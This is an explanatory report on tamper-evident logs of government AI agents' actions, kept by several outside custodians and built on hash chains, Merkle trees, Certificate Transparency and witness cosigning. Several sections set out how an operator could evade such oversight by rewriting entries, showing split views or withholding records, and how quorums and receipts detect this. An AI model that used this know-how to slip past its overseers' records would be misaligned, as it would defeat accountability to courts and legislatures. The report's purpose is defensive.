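# Tamper-evident logs of government AI actions held by several oversight bodies

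## What is a log with several custodians, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A log with several custodians is a record of what a government's AI systems do, with copies held by several public bodies outside the control of the executive, the branch of government that runs the departments and agencies. Each time a system takes a step that has an effect outside it, separate software records the step, and copies go immediately to each of these bodies. The design relies on mathematics that exposes later changes to the record, and on the custodians having their own copies. It is meant to establish, months or years later, what an agency's AI systems did and on whose orders, without relying on the agency's own account.

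In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in other software by itself, to administer disability payments. In March, an official instructs the agent to stop one claimant's payment because she did not answer a review letter, and the agent stops it. At her appeal in September, the agency's database lists undeclared earnings as the reason. The claimant remembers a clerk mentioning a letter on the telephone, but she has nothing in writing. Someone may have corrected an honest mistake, or may have replaced a weak reason with a stronger one when the appeal came in. The agency holds the only record and its staff can edit it, so a judge who looks at the database in September cannot tell which happened.

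Suppose instead that in March, when the agent stopped the payment, the national audit office, a committee of the legislature and the court's registry each received a copy of the record. The judge can ask for the March version. If it mentions the review letter, the agency has to explain who added the earnings to the record and when. If it already mentions earnings, the claimant's suspicion about the database was wrong, and the appeal can move on to whether she had any. The judge cannot learn from the copies whether the letter was ever sent, and if the official gave the agent a false reason in March, every copy will contain it.

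### The basic terms

An AI action is a step an AI system takes that has an effect outside the system, such as issuing a decision, stopping a payment, searching a database or sending a command. An entry is the log's record of one AI action, and the recorder is the software or hardware that writes entries. The operator is the body that runs the log, often the same agency that runs the AI system. A custodian is a body outside the operator's control that receives and keeps its own copy of the entries.

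A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing any part, even one letter of the reason for stopping a payment, produces a different one. A custodian that held only the hash of the March entry could tell the judge that the September version was not the original, but somebody must hold the entry itself to tell her what the original said.

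The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature on the March entry shows that the entry came from whoever holds the agency's key and that nobody has changed it since. But it does not stop the agency from signing a second version in September. Linking the entries in a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before, does not solve this either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a chain can pass every check and still have been rewritten, unless another party holds an earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

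The operator of an append-only log may only add entries at the end. If the agency did learn of undeclared earnings in June, it would add a June entry and leave the March entry unchanged.

A tamper-evident log is built so that alteration can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. The term is more accurate than "tamper-proof", which operators often claim for their logs and which Zhao lists among the things that no evidence can establish. A standard technical treatment, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), assumes that nobody trusts the operator, who writes, stores and signs the whole log. Crosby and Wallach regard it as impractical to stop such an operator from destroying or altering files in its own custody. A log can be designed to make the alteration detectable, provided that attackers cannot forge signatures or find two texts with the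 same hash. The scheme also needs at least one incorruptible auditor, because tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

Crosby and Wallach leave the keeping of extra copies outside their scope, and custodians fill that role. With detection alone, the judge would learn that the agency had changed or deleted the March entry, but she would need a custodian's copy to read the original. Neither detection nor copies help with an AI action that the recorder never wrote down.

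### Why AI sharpens an old problem

Officials lost and rewrote files long before they had computers, but the involvement of other people helped restrain them. A caseworker ordered to stop a payment on a thin pretext may refuse, keep a copy of the order, or tell a journalist.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that AI agents would by default remove much of this. Human subordinates have job protection when they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president, and have their own moral and political commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect such incentives in AI systems, which agencies will optimise for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. Leaks would mostly stop too. The Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the Snowden disclosures became public because employees spoke, but engineers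 will build government AI to keep secrets, and officials may come to prefer it for their most controversial work for that reason. The paper adds that AI systems may act too fast for a court to intervene beforehand, and that an action taken online may carry no sign that a government was behind it.

A log can supply the memory that a human caseworker would have had, though it does not make an agent more likely to refuse an instruction. If a caseworker handled a case in March, a court could question them under oath in September. By then, an agent may be running on a different model, with no trace of its March session except what somebody kept. A log also helps with attribution, provided that the recorder is placed at a point the action must pass through.

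The authors present all this as a hypothesis about the future, and say that the most advanced AI has yet to transform how the executive branch works. By contrast, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. Both arguments can be right, since an automated agency could produce far more evidence than a human one and still show less of it to outsiders. The AI company is also poorly placed to keep a second record because, as Forethought notes, government contracts often require it to retain no data.

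Rozenshtein, one of the three scholars, raised the concern about central control in an earlier lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). American lawyers have long argued over the "unitary executive", the theory that all executive authority flows through the president, who must therefore control all of it. Rozenshtein observes that the real limit on this control has been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, who can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it.

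Rozenshtein argues that AI could lift that limit by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. An administration would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then run memos, agendas and recommendations through it to check whether they fit his views. The president would in effect have a view on every wetlands permit and every rule on organic labels, including many he had never thought about. Staff would occasionally show him a sample of the decisions to keep the model accurate. Rozenshtein treats this as the most dramatic of five ways in which AI concentrates power. The other four, which widen what a president can do, are emergency powers, near-total enforcement of the law, mass persuasion, and what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box" of opaque AI inside national security secrecy.

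He says that today's tools are enough for all of it, but the public evidence so far is more modest. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a senior budget official has suggested using AI to keep the work of government consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". One agency in the health department already uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Screening documents against written orders is a step towards predicting what a president would want, though still some way short of it. It also complicates the disability case, because the "official's instruction" might be a standing preference built into the software, and an entry that recorded only the name of the person at the keyboard would omit it.

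All of these authors accept a role for AI in government. Rozenshtein expects faster service, better compliance and less bias, and concedes that automated enforcement might be more consistent and accurate than human enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues disagree among themselves about how large a role AI should have, but they agree that it should have one, and they see benefits in a president being able to carry out the programme he was elected on. Forethought worries that some of its own rules would slow adoption, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. A log fits that preference fairly well, because the agency remains free to act and only has to keep and share a record.

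### How much government AI there is to log

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, compiles the official US count from an annual inventory of agencies' AI use cases. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. Of these, 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those.

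It is less clear how fast the number is growing. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, and its other figures imply a 2024 total of roughly 2,130, so the two use different baselines. Some of the rise also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and told FedScoop that its reporting had changed more than its use of AI.

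The list already includes benefits work like that in the disability case. Brookings counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, but its count does not separate systems that could stop a payment from those that only help staff.

For a log, the inventory's omissions matter more than its total. It leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, other agencies' national security uses, and AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team set up in 2025. Ordinary commercial products appear only in consolidated form because, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), listing every instance would be impracticable. Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency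 manages the risk.

The inventory also lists systems rather than individual actions. One line might cover a dozen AI actions a year or several million, and nothing in it would help the judge with the March entry. OMB, the only office agencies must report to, is itself part of the executive branch.

### Who has proposed which part

Forethought's article proposes much more than an inventory. It recommends comprehensive logging of government AI use, with the logs treated as federal records, a legal status that restricts when an agency may destroy them. It also recommends systems that automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, ideally congressional committees or something like the court that reviews intelligence surveillance in secret. It proposes giving the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. It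 does not mention hashes or signatures, or propose sending copies outside the agency as each action happens.

An earlier report, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), comes closer on both points, although it is addressed mainly to the organisations that develop AI. It recommends that they log and review how people use their systems, and share information about high-stakes uses with several trusted parties, including legislators from all the major political parties. It also suggests hashing a finished model and storing the hash in several safe places, so that people can check later that nobody has tampered with the model. This applies the idea of several custodians to the model itself rather than to a record of what the model does.

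O'Keefe and colleagues ask, as research questions, whether government AI could send designated committees automatic updates in real time, comply with congressional subpoenas on its own, or report wrongdoing to Congress. They do not say that it should. Rozenshtein's lecture proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to see classified systems, but does not propose a log. He warns that the agencies might capture the inspector general's office.

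The methods for detecting tampering come from security engineering and predate the current worry about AI. In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey described how a machine could keep a log so that an intruder who later took it over could not alter the earlier entries undetected. Crosby and Wallach replaced the simple chain of hashes with a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree), so that checking a very large log takes little computation. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, uses such logs on a huge scale. *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same technique for the actions of AI agents. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which presents a way to issue receipts for AI decisions, credits its underlying methods to this earlier work and cautions that logging can support human oversight but does not amount to it.

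The remaining element, which the disability case depended on, is that an audit office, a committee and a court receive a copy of the record soon after the action. Neither Forethought's list of proposals for government nor the questions posed by O'Keefe and colleagues include this. It combines the demand in policy writing that outsiders see what government AI does with an engineering method that lets them check that what they see has not changed.

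## How does a log reveal that a record was changed?

At the September appeal, the judge has to find out whether the agency's record of the stopped payment is the one it wrote in March. Every method for doing this relies on the fact that, in practice, nobody can find two different texts with the same hash. If an outsider has kept the right hash since March, the agency cannot produce a different March record that matches it. The methods differ in how much the outsider has to keep and how much work each check takes.

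### A chain of hashes

The simplest arrangement is a hash chain. H stands for the hash function, || for joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_i for the chain's hash after entry number i:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)`

The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Suppose the log has eight entries and the stopped payment is entry 3. The operator's software joins h_2 to entry 3 and hashes the result to get h_3, then does the same with h_3 and entry 4 to get h_4, and so on up to h_8. If someone at the agency later changes the reason in entry 3, recalculating the chain gives a different h_3 and different values for every later hash, because each hash depends on the one before it. An auditor who has the entries and the original h_8 can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches.

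But an agency that holds the only copy can change the reason, recalculate h_3 to h_8 and sign the new h_8 in a fraction of a second. Only an original hash held outside the agency would expose the change. If the audit office received h_6 on 31 March, any later change to the first six entries will produce a different h_6. The audit office needs only the 32-byte hash to detect the change, not the entries themselves.

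Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, whose goal Crosby and Wallach call "forward integrity", assumes that the machine could be trusted until an attacker took control of it. That assumption does not suit an agency that runs both the AI system and the log, because the agency may already have a reason to mislead when it writes an entry.

The chain's weakness is that checking an entry takes more work as the log grows. To show that entry 3 belongs to a chain ending in h_8, the agency has to supply everything that came after entry 3, because the auditor must repeat every step. This is little work with eight entries, but in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach estimate that checking one randomly chosen entry takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. They conclude that chains suit only small logs, or logs where every auditor already receives every entry. Custodians with full copies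 do receive every entry, so a chain would work well enough for them, but not for the judge or for a witness, which is a body that checks and countersigns the log's state without holding its contents.

### A tree of hashes

In a Merkle tree, the operator hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues pairing until one hash remains. For the eight entries the tree looks like this:

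```
                        top
                   /           \
            N1-4                   N5-8
           /    \                 /    \
       N1-2      N3-4         N5-6      N7-8
       /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
      L1  L2    L3  L4       L5  L6    L7  L8
```

L3 is the hash of entry 3, the stopped payment. N3-4 is the hash of L3 and L4 joined together, N1-4 is the hash of N1-2 and N3-4, and the top hash depends on all eight entries. The operator signs a statement, called the tree head, that gives the log's size and top hash. Outsiders keep this statement.

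To show the judge that entry 3 is in the log, the agency gives her the entry and three hashes: L4, N1-2 and N5-8. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. Her software then takes four steps:

1. It hashes entry 3 to get L3.
2. It hashes L3 with L4 to get N3-4.
3. It hashes N1-2 with N3-4 to get N1-4.
4. It hashes N1-4 with N5-8 and compares the result with the top hash in the tree head.

If the root hash the judge computes matches the log's root hash, the log contains entry 3 exactly as she is reading it. She has seen hashes of other claimants' entries, but not the entries themselves. If the agency has changed the reason in its database and done nothing else, the first step gives a different hash for entry 3 (L3). This changes the root hash she computes in the last step, so the inclusion check fails.

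A more careful agency would change entry 3, rebuild the tree by recalculating L3, N3-4, N1-4 and the top hash, and sign a new tree head. The inclusion proof for the altered entry would then succeed against the new tree head. *Right to History* applies such a tree to AI agents, but its guarantees don't cover the case where someone with full control of the machine stops the logging software, edits the stored entries and rebuilds the tree.

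An outsider with an older tree head can detect the rebuilding by asking for a consistency proof. Suppose the log had six entries on 31 March, when the audit office received a tree head. Its top hash was the hash of N1-4 and N5-6. In September the log has eight entries, and the audit office asks for proof that the first six are still the same. The agency has to send three hashes, N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8, and the audit office uses them for two calculations:

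- It hashes N1-4 with N5-6. The result must equal the top hash from March.
- It hashes N5-6 with N7-8 to get N5-8, then hashes N1-4 with N5-8. The result must equal the top hash from September.

N1-4 and N5-6 together cover the first six entries, and both calculations use them. If each result matches its tree head, the two tree heads cover the same first six entries. If the agency has rewritten entry 3, the March calculation needs the original N1-4 and the September calculation needs the new one. The proof contains only one value for N1-4, so one of the calculations fails whichever value the agency sends. The agency signed both tree heads, so it cannot deny having issued either.

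The failure shows that something among the first six entries changed, but not what. A custodian with the original entries can find the change quickly by comparing its own tree with the agency's from the top down. N5-6 matches, but N1-4 differs, as do N3-4 below it and L3 below that. The custodian then reads its own copy of entry 3.

These proofs reveal a change only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will compare a particular tree head with a later one, it can tamper with the entries under it. They propose giving every tree head some chance of being checked. If auditors pick tree heads at random, an operator who tampers regularly has almost no chance of escaping notice.

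### Why entries and pairs need different hashes

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rules for such a tree. The document is also known by its number, RFC 9162, in the series that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes. Before hashing an entry, the software puts a byte with the value 0 in front of it. Before hashing a pair of hashes, it puts a byte with the value 1 in front:

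`L3 = H(0x00 || entry_3)`

`N3-4 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)`

Without these bytes, the same top hash could stand for two different logs. N3-4 would be the hash of L3 and L4 joined. An operator could present those 64 bytes as an entry, and the entry's hash would be N3-4. If it did the same with the other three pairs, it could present a log of four meaningless entries with the same top hash as the real log of eight. With the extra bytes, the hash of an entry and the hash of a pair always come from different inputs, so the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Cryptographers call protection against such a substitute "second preimage resistance".

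When a log's size is not a power of two, the software splits the list at the largest power of two below its length. A log of six entries therefore consists of a group of four and a group of two, which is why N1-4 and N5-6 were enough to rebuild the March top hash.

### How large the proofs are, and how fast a log can run

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log of a million entries has about 20 levels, so with 32-byte hashes, about 640 bytes are enough to prove that any one entry is in the log. A log of a billion entries needs about 960 bytes. Laurie and colleagues give a limit for consistency proofs of at most one hash more than the number of levels.

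The prototype in *Right to History* produced inclusion proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. It handled about 400 agent actions a second and typically delayed each by less than 1.3 milliseconds.

Crosby and Wallach tested a much larger log. They collected four million events from 13 servers in their university department over 106 hours, and replayed them 20 times to make 80 million. The events took up 14.0 gigabytes and the tree added another 13.6. A proof for an event chosen at random from the whole log averaged 3,100 bytes, compared with the 800 megabytes a chain would need. A single path of 20-byte hashes would take only about 540 bytes, but their proofs also carry searchable labels and a path to the newest event.

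The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core of an ordinary desktop computer. Signing took 83% of the time. Crosby and Wallach estimated that the rate would rise to 10,500 if other hardware did the signing, and measured a maximum of 38,000 when the core only inserted events. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 for events scattered across the disk. Crosby and Wallach recommend stronger algorithms than the ones they timed. The stronger hashes would be about a third slower, but the stronger signatures would be faster, so the log as a whole need not slow down.

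For an auditor, the labels may matter as much as the speed. The software attaches a label to each entry and combines the labels on the way up the tree, so that each node summarizes everything below it. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a bank that records the largest transaction under each node. An auditor who asks for every transaction above a certain amount gets a list and a proof that the operator has left none out. A benefits agency could label the entries that stop a payment, and an auditor could then ask for all of them without reading the rest of the log. But the proof relies on the labels being correct, so the search will miss any stopped payment that the recorder fails to mark as one.

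### How Certificate Transparency began

The largest use of these trees grew out of an intruder's tampering with the logs. A browser connecting to a website relies on a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency* (2014), explains that several hundred authorities can each vouch for any site, so a failure at one endangers the customers of all the others.

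DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, failed in this way in July 2011. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that an intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates and had issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar generally stored its log files on the same servers, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering with them. According to the trade publication CIO, the investigators could not determine which servers had issued the rogue certificates because logs had been deleted. Laurie puts the number of fraudulent certificates at 531 or more and says the final count may never be known. In August, someone used one of them to intercept the connections of people in Iran.

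The missing records made the damage worse. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that nobody could cancel the rogue certificates one by one without a full list of them. Browsers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. The Dutch government also used DigiNotar, and Laurie reports that the loss of trust stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and clearing customs electronically.

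In November 2011, Google engineers Laurie and Langley proposed a way to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a certificate authority to issue a certificate without the site owner's knowledge (*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*). Authorities or site owners would enter every public certificate in an append-only log with a signed Merkle tree. Browsers would require proof that a certificate was in a log, and site owners would check the logs for certificates they had not requested. Google launched its first logs in March 2013, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*.

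Each entry contains a certificate and the further certificates that link it to an authority the log recognises. The operator cannot always add an entry at once, because it has to make copies of the log in different places agree. Laurie says that this could take hours or even days, and that the authorities refused to wait. The log server therefore replies immediately with a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours, according to Certificate Transparency. Newer logs are much quicker. John Schanck, replying to Valsorda (2026) in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, gives their usual limit as one minute.

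### How AI actions differ from certificates

Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, as long as there is a rule for what to admit. The hashing would work as well for the record of the stopped payment as for a certificate. Several other features of Certificate Transparency would be harder to adapt.

Anyone can download the public logs of website certificates, and a site's owner can recognise a certificate that she did not request. A government could not publish a log entry about a disability claim, and some entries would be classified. The people affected would also be less able to spot a problem than site owners are. A claimant knows when her payment stops, but someone whose file an AI system searched may never find out, so custodians would have to do much of the checking for them.

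Web certificates follow a standard format, and a log can reject any that do not lead back to a recognised authority. AI actions range from a benefits decision to a command sent to a machine, and each kind needs different details. The browser relies on the certificate itself, so anyone can compare the certificate with its log entry, whereas an entry about an AI action describes something that happened in another system.

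The number of entries is a less clear difference, because certificates are now numerous. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), citing data from Cloudflare Radar, reports that 10.94 billion were logged in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,400 a second across many logs. The US inventory of government AI has no comparable figure. An agency that recorded every database search could easily produce far more entries than decisions.

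Experience with certificate logs suggests that storing and reading the entries would cause more trouble than hashing them. Cloudflare, which runs some of these logs, describes databases of 5 to 10 terabytes that must answer tens of millions of requests a day. Monitors can also fall behind. Stradling (2025), in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, reported that the monitoring service crt.sh was about 90 million entries behind on a single log because the log limited how fast crt.sh could download them. Another monitor had no backlog on the same log. Laurie warned in 2014 that if logs became too large for anyone to watch, they might as well not exist.

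### What a successful check establishes

If every check succeeds in the disability case, the judge knows that entry 3 was in the log, word for word, by 31 March. The date comes from the audit office's record of when it received the tree head, because the agency could write any date on the tree head itself. If the audit office also received an earlier tree head on 1 March, when the log had two entries, and the two tree heads are consistent, the agency must have added entry 3 between those dates. Crosby and Wallach suggest that an operator could publish its tree heads at regular intervals, for example in a newspaper, so that anyone could date an entry this way.

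The agency can change an entry without failing a later check until it sends out a tree head that covers the entry. If it sends out tree heads only at the end of each day, it can change a morning entry until then. To make changes detectable sooner, the agency needs to send tree heads much more often or send each entry to the custodians immediately.

The mathematics does not check whether an entry is true, so the inclusion proof for a false reason will succeed. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that their design cannot keep junk out of a log. It requires trusting whoever submits an event to behave correctly at that moment, though not afterwards. In the disability case, this means trusting the recorder in March.

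The judge and the audit office also need to see the same log. The first version of the IETF's rules, *Certificate Transparency* (2013), described the logs as "untrusted". In the 2021 version, Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because a dishonest operator could show different versions of it to different people.

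## How do several custodians stop the operator from hiding or forking the record?

An agency that wants to hide something from its custodians can delete or rewrite entries, show different custodians different versions of the log, or send them nothing. Full copies held outside the agency protect against most deletion and rewriting. The other two attacks require extra rules, because an agency can give each custodian a log that passes every check described so far and still mislead all of them.

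### Deleting or rewriting entries

In the disability case, the agency can rewrite or delete its own version of the March entry, but not the three custodians' copies. If the agency claims in September that the audit office's copy is wrong, the judge checks that copy against the tree head the agency signed in March. If the hashes match, the copy contains the text the agency signed for, even if every other custodian has lost its own. The judge therefore does not have to decide whom to believe or count how many custodians agree.

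One custodian with a full copy is enough to restore the record. A witness holds only tree heads, so it can prove a change but has no text to give the judge. But it needs very little storage and learns nothing about the claimants. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses ignore what a log contains, so the same witness can serve almost any log.

A government could combine a few custodians with a larger number of witnesses. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), a draft design for website certificates, allows a similar mixture. All the outside signers in that design check that the log has only grown, and some also keep a copy of its contents.

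### Showing different logs to different custodians

Suppose the agency already expects trouble in March and sends the committee and the court different logs, which is called a split view. Entry 3 gives the unanswered letter as the reason in the committee's log and undeclared earnings in the court's. Each log has its own tree and signed tree heads. The inclusion and consistency proofs all succeed for both bodies, because nobody has ever changed either version.

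The two bodies can discover the split by comparing tree heads. If each has a tree head for six entries, the top hashes should be identical, and here they differ. If the committee's tree head covers six entries and the court's covers eight, either body can ask the agency for a consistency proof between the two, which the agency will be unable to produce. The agency also cannot merge the logs later without detection, because no future tree head can be consistent with both versions of entry 3. It has to keep the logs separate permanently, and a single comparison years later will still expose the split.

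The designers of Certificate Transparency wanted web browsers to do this, and called it "gossip". Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains why this did not happen. Browsers have no obvious way of finding and contacting one another. The IETF started writing a specification but abandoned it after it became complicated. The blog's author knows of no browser that implemented gossip. In the 2021 rules, Laurie and colleagues still describe gossip as an area of research and leave it undefined.

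Certificate Transparency achieved near-universal logging because Chrome started rejecting certificates that lacked signed promises from log operators. But browsers do not normally check that an operator kept its promise, because asking the log for an inclusion proof would tell the operator which website the user was visiting. Chrome partly compensates by requiring promises from two or three logs, so a dishonest certificate authority needs the help of at least two dishonest logs. Chrome also checks a small sample of connections against Google's own knowledge of the logs. Educated Guesswork points out that this check can reveal an unlogged certificate only afterwards, and that it depends on trusting Google.

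Neither obstacle applies to a handful of public bodies, because they know how to reach one another and a tree head reveals nothing about a claimant. Educated Guesswork says that the services that read whole certificate logs can easily exchange tree heads, and that Apple's iMessage exchanges them between users' devices, which already communicate. A small program could compare the custodians' tree heads daily, as long as it used a connection the agency did not control.

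### Signatures from outside the agency

A comparison reveals a split view only after somebody may have relied on it. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, propose collecting signatures from outsiders first. Applied to the agency's log, witness cosigning would work as follows:

1. The agency sends each witness its new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last tree head that the witness signed.
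2. The witness checks the proof. If it fails, the witness refuses to sign and raises an alarm.
3. If the proof succeeds, the witness signs the tree head and returns it.
4. The agency attaches the signatures to the tree head.
5. The judge's software accepts an entry only if its tree head carries enough of these signatures.

Custodians can sign in the same way. The judge can check the signatures without contacting anyone, so the method protects her even if an attacker controls her network connection. Cosigning also makes the agency's signing key less useful to a thief, who could otherwise sign a false log and show it to one court without the agency's knowledge. He would now also have to show the log to honest witnesses.

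Syta and colleagues built a prototype in which more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Most of their engineering goes into combining thousands of signatures into one short one, which five public bodies would not need to do. They say attaching separate signatures is practical for tens of witnesses, and perhaps a few hundred.

A single outside signature does not rule out a split view. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), an open-source logging project, explains that a witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting log. If the agency shows one log to the audit office and another to the court, each can honestly sign the log it sees. Requiring enough signatures that the two groups of signers must overlap protects against this.

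### How many signatures to require

The quorum, k, is the number of the n signers who must sign a tree head. Two conflicting tree heads need 2k signatures between them. Since there are only n signers, at least 2k − n of them must sign both. An honest signer will not sign both, because the second tree head fails the consistency check against the first.

The log stops if so many signers refuse that fewer than k are left, which takes n − k + 1 refusals. With five signers, the choices are:

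| Signatures required (k) | Signers who must sign both tree heads (2k − n) | Refusals that block the log (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a quorum of three of five signers, one dishonest signer is enough for a split view. The agency shows one log to two of the honest signers and a different log to the other two, and the dishonest signer signs both. Raising the quorum to four means the agency needs three dishonest signers, but it also lets any two signers block the log by refusing to sign or being offline.

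A quorum of four is the only one in the table that tolerates any single bad signer. A quorum of three fails if one signer helps the agency deceive the others, and a quorum of five fails if one signer refuses to sign. Syta and colleagues give the general rule, from research on computer networks with faulty members. To tolerate f bad signers, a log needs at least 3f + 1 signers and a quorum of 2f + 1. To tolerate two, a government would need seven signers and a quorum of five.

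This arithmetic assumes that the signers are independent. Transparency.dev reports that 15 small dedicated witness devices are running with custodians around the world, but counts them as a single "reputational unit" because one team, Google's TrustFabric, operates the network. Five public offices that answered to the same minister should also count as one. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into groups, each with its own signature threshold, so a government could require at least one signature from a body of the legislature and one from a court.

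Much of the technology is ready to use. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines what a witness signs, and a common protocol for requesting a signature also existed by the start of 2025, according to Transparency.dev. The IETF draft *CLL* (August 2026) covers logs like the agency's, in which the operator typically enters hashes of its own signed records and outside witnesses check the log's state. The draft is an individual's proposal, not an agreed standard.

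The services that run witnesses are less mature than the formats. In 2026, Transparency.dev listed the Google team's witnesses as staging (trial) systems and was still preparing one for production use. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the Navigli witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that its uptime monitoring does not page anyone. A government could adopt the formats today, but it would probably have to arrange a dependable service itself.

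### Sending nothing

Cosigning shows that everyone sees the same log, but the log may still be incomplete. The agency could leave the stopped payment out of every copy.

Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. The recorder numbers each entry in order before the operator handles it, so a custodian that receives entries 2 and 4 knows that entry 3 is missing. In Syta and colleagues' design, witnesses check that the numbers rise and that the hash chain is intact. The numbers reveal omissions only if the operator does not assign them. Otherwise, the operator could drop the stopped payment, give its number to the next AI action, and leave no gap.

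The custodians also cannot see a gap until a later entry arrives. If the agency sends entries 1 and 2 and then stops, they cannot tell whether it is withholding entry 3 or has nothing to report. To remove that doubt, the agency has to send a signed tree head at fixed intervals, even when there are no new entries. Laurie and colleagues require the operator of a certificate log to sign the same top hash again with a new timestamp if no certificates arrive within a set period. The public directory of encryption keys in Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* issues a new tree head once a day if nothing has been added.

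If tree heads are due every hour, the custodians notice a missing one within the hour. An agency that wants to hide the stopped payment therefore has to sign a statement every hour that the log contains only two entries, and the claimant's decision letter can later prove that statement false.

The custodians also need to check that each tree head is recent, because an agency could keep sending one of them a tree head from before the entry it wants to hide. Valsorda left this check out of the first version of his monitoring tool. He later recommended checking the timestamps on witnesses' signatures, which took about 15 lines of code. Sigsum puts a timestamp in each tree head for the same reason.

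### Receipts before an action takes effect

A stricter rule makes the AI's action depend on the log. When the agent prepares the command to stop a payment, the recorder sends the entry to the five outside bodies. Each returns a receipt, a signed confirmation that the entry has arrived or is in the log. The payment system carries out the command only when it has four receipts, so if the agency withholds the entry, the payment continues.

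This requires a payment system that checks the receipts and that the agency cannot reconfigure to skip the check. Benjamin and colleagues use the same order for website certificates. The certificate authority first enters the certificate's details in its log, then collects signatures from outside parties. The finished certificate includes those signatures, and a browser can refuse a certificate with too few.

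If the judge is to read the March entry in September, at least one receipt has to come from a custodian, and preferably more than one in case a copy is lost. Four receipts from witnesses would show that the entry was in the log, but the agency might be the only body that has its text.

Logs can issue receipts quickly. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) describes a certificate log that adds entries once a second and issues a receipt only after the entry is in the tree. The receipt takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most, without outside witnesses. A disability payment can easily wait that long, but an agent that searched a database 200 times in a row and waited 0.7 seconds each time would lose more than two minutes.

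Syta and colleagues regard this waiting as the most important limitation of cosigning, and consider the method better suited to batches than to urgent individual actions. A single tree head can cover every entry from the last second, so cosigning can handle many actions, but each one still has to wait for its batch. Long waits may also break existing software. In another exchange on the Sigsum mailing list (2024), a log's developer said that a delay of about ten seconds would be a breaking change for the programs that used it. Someone replied that about three seconds might be possible.

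An agency that needs receipts to act cannot do so when too few custodians are online. Valsorda discusses an availability target of 99%, which allows about 22 hours of downtime in three months. Suppose each of five custodians just meets that target and their failures are unrelated. A quorum of three would be unavailable for a little over a minute in three months, a quorum of four for about two hours, and a quorum of five for more than four days.

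In practice, some failures would happen at the same time. In reply to Valsorda, Ben Laurie warned of outages that could take down many logs at once. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt, which runs certificate logs, said he believed the logs of three operators all relied on Amazon's cloud service. Custodians that rented storage from the same company would have the same weakness.

The agency's best policy during an outage depends on which mistake would be worse. In the disability case, a sensible rule would require the agent to have receipts before it stops payments, but let it continue making payments without them. If continuing payments also required receipts, a failure at two custodians could leave claimants without money.

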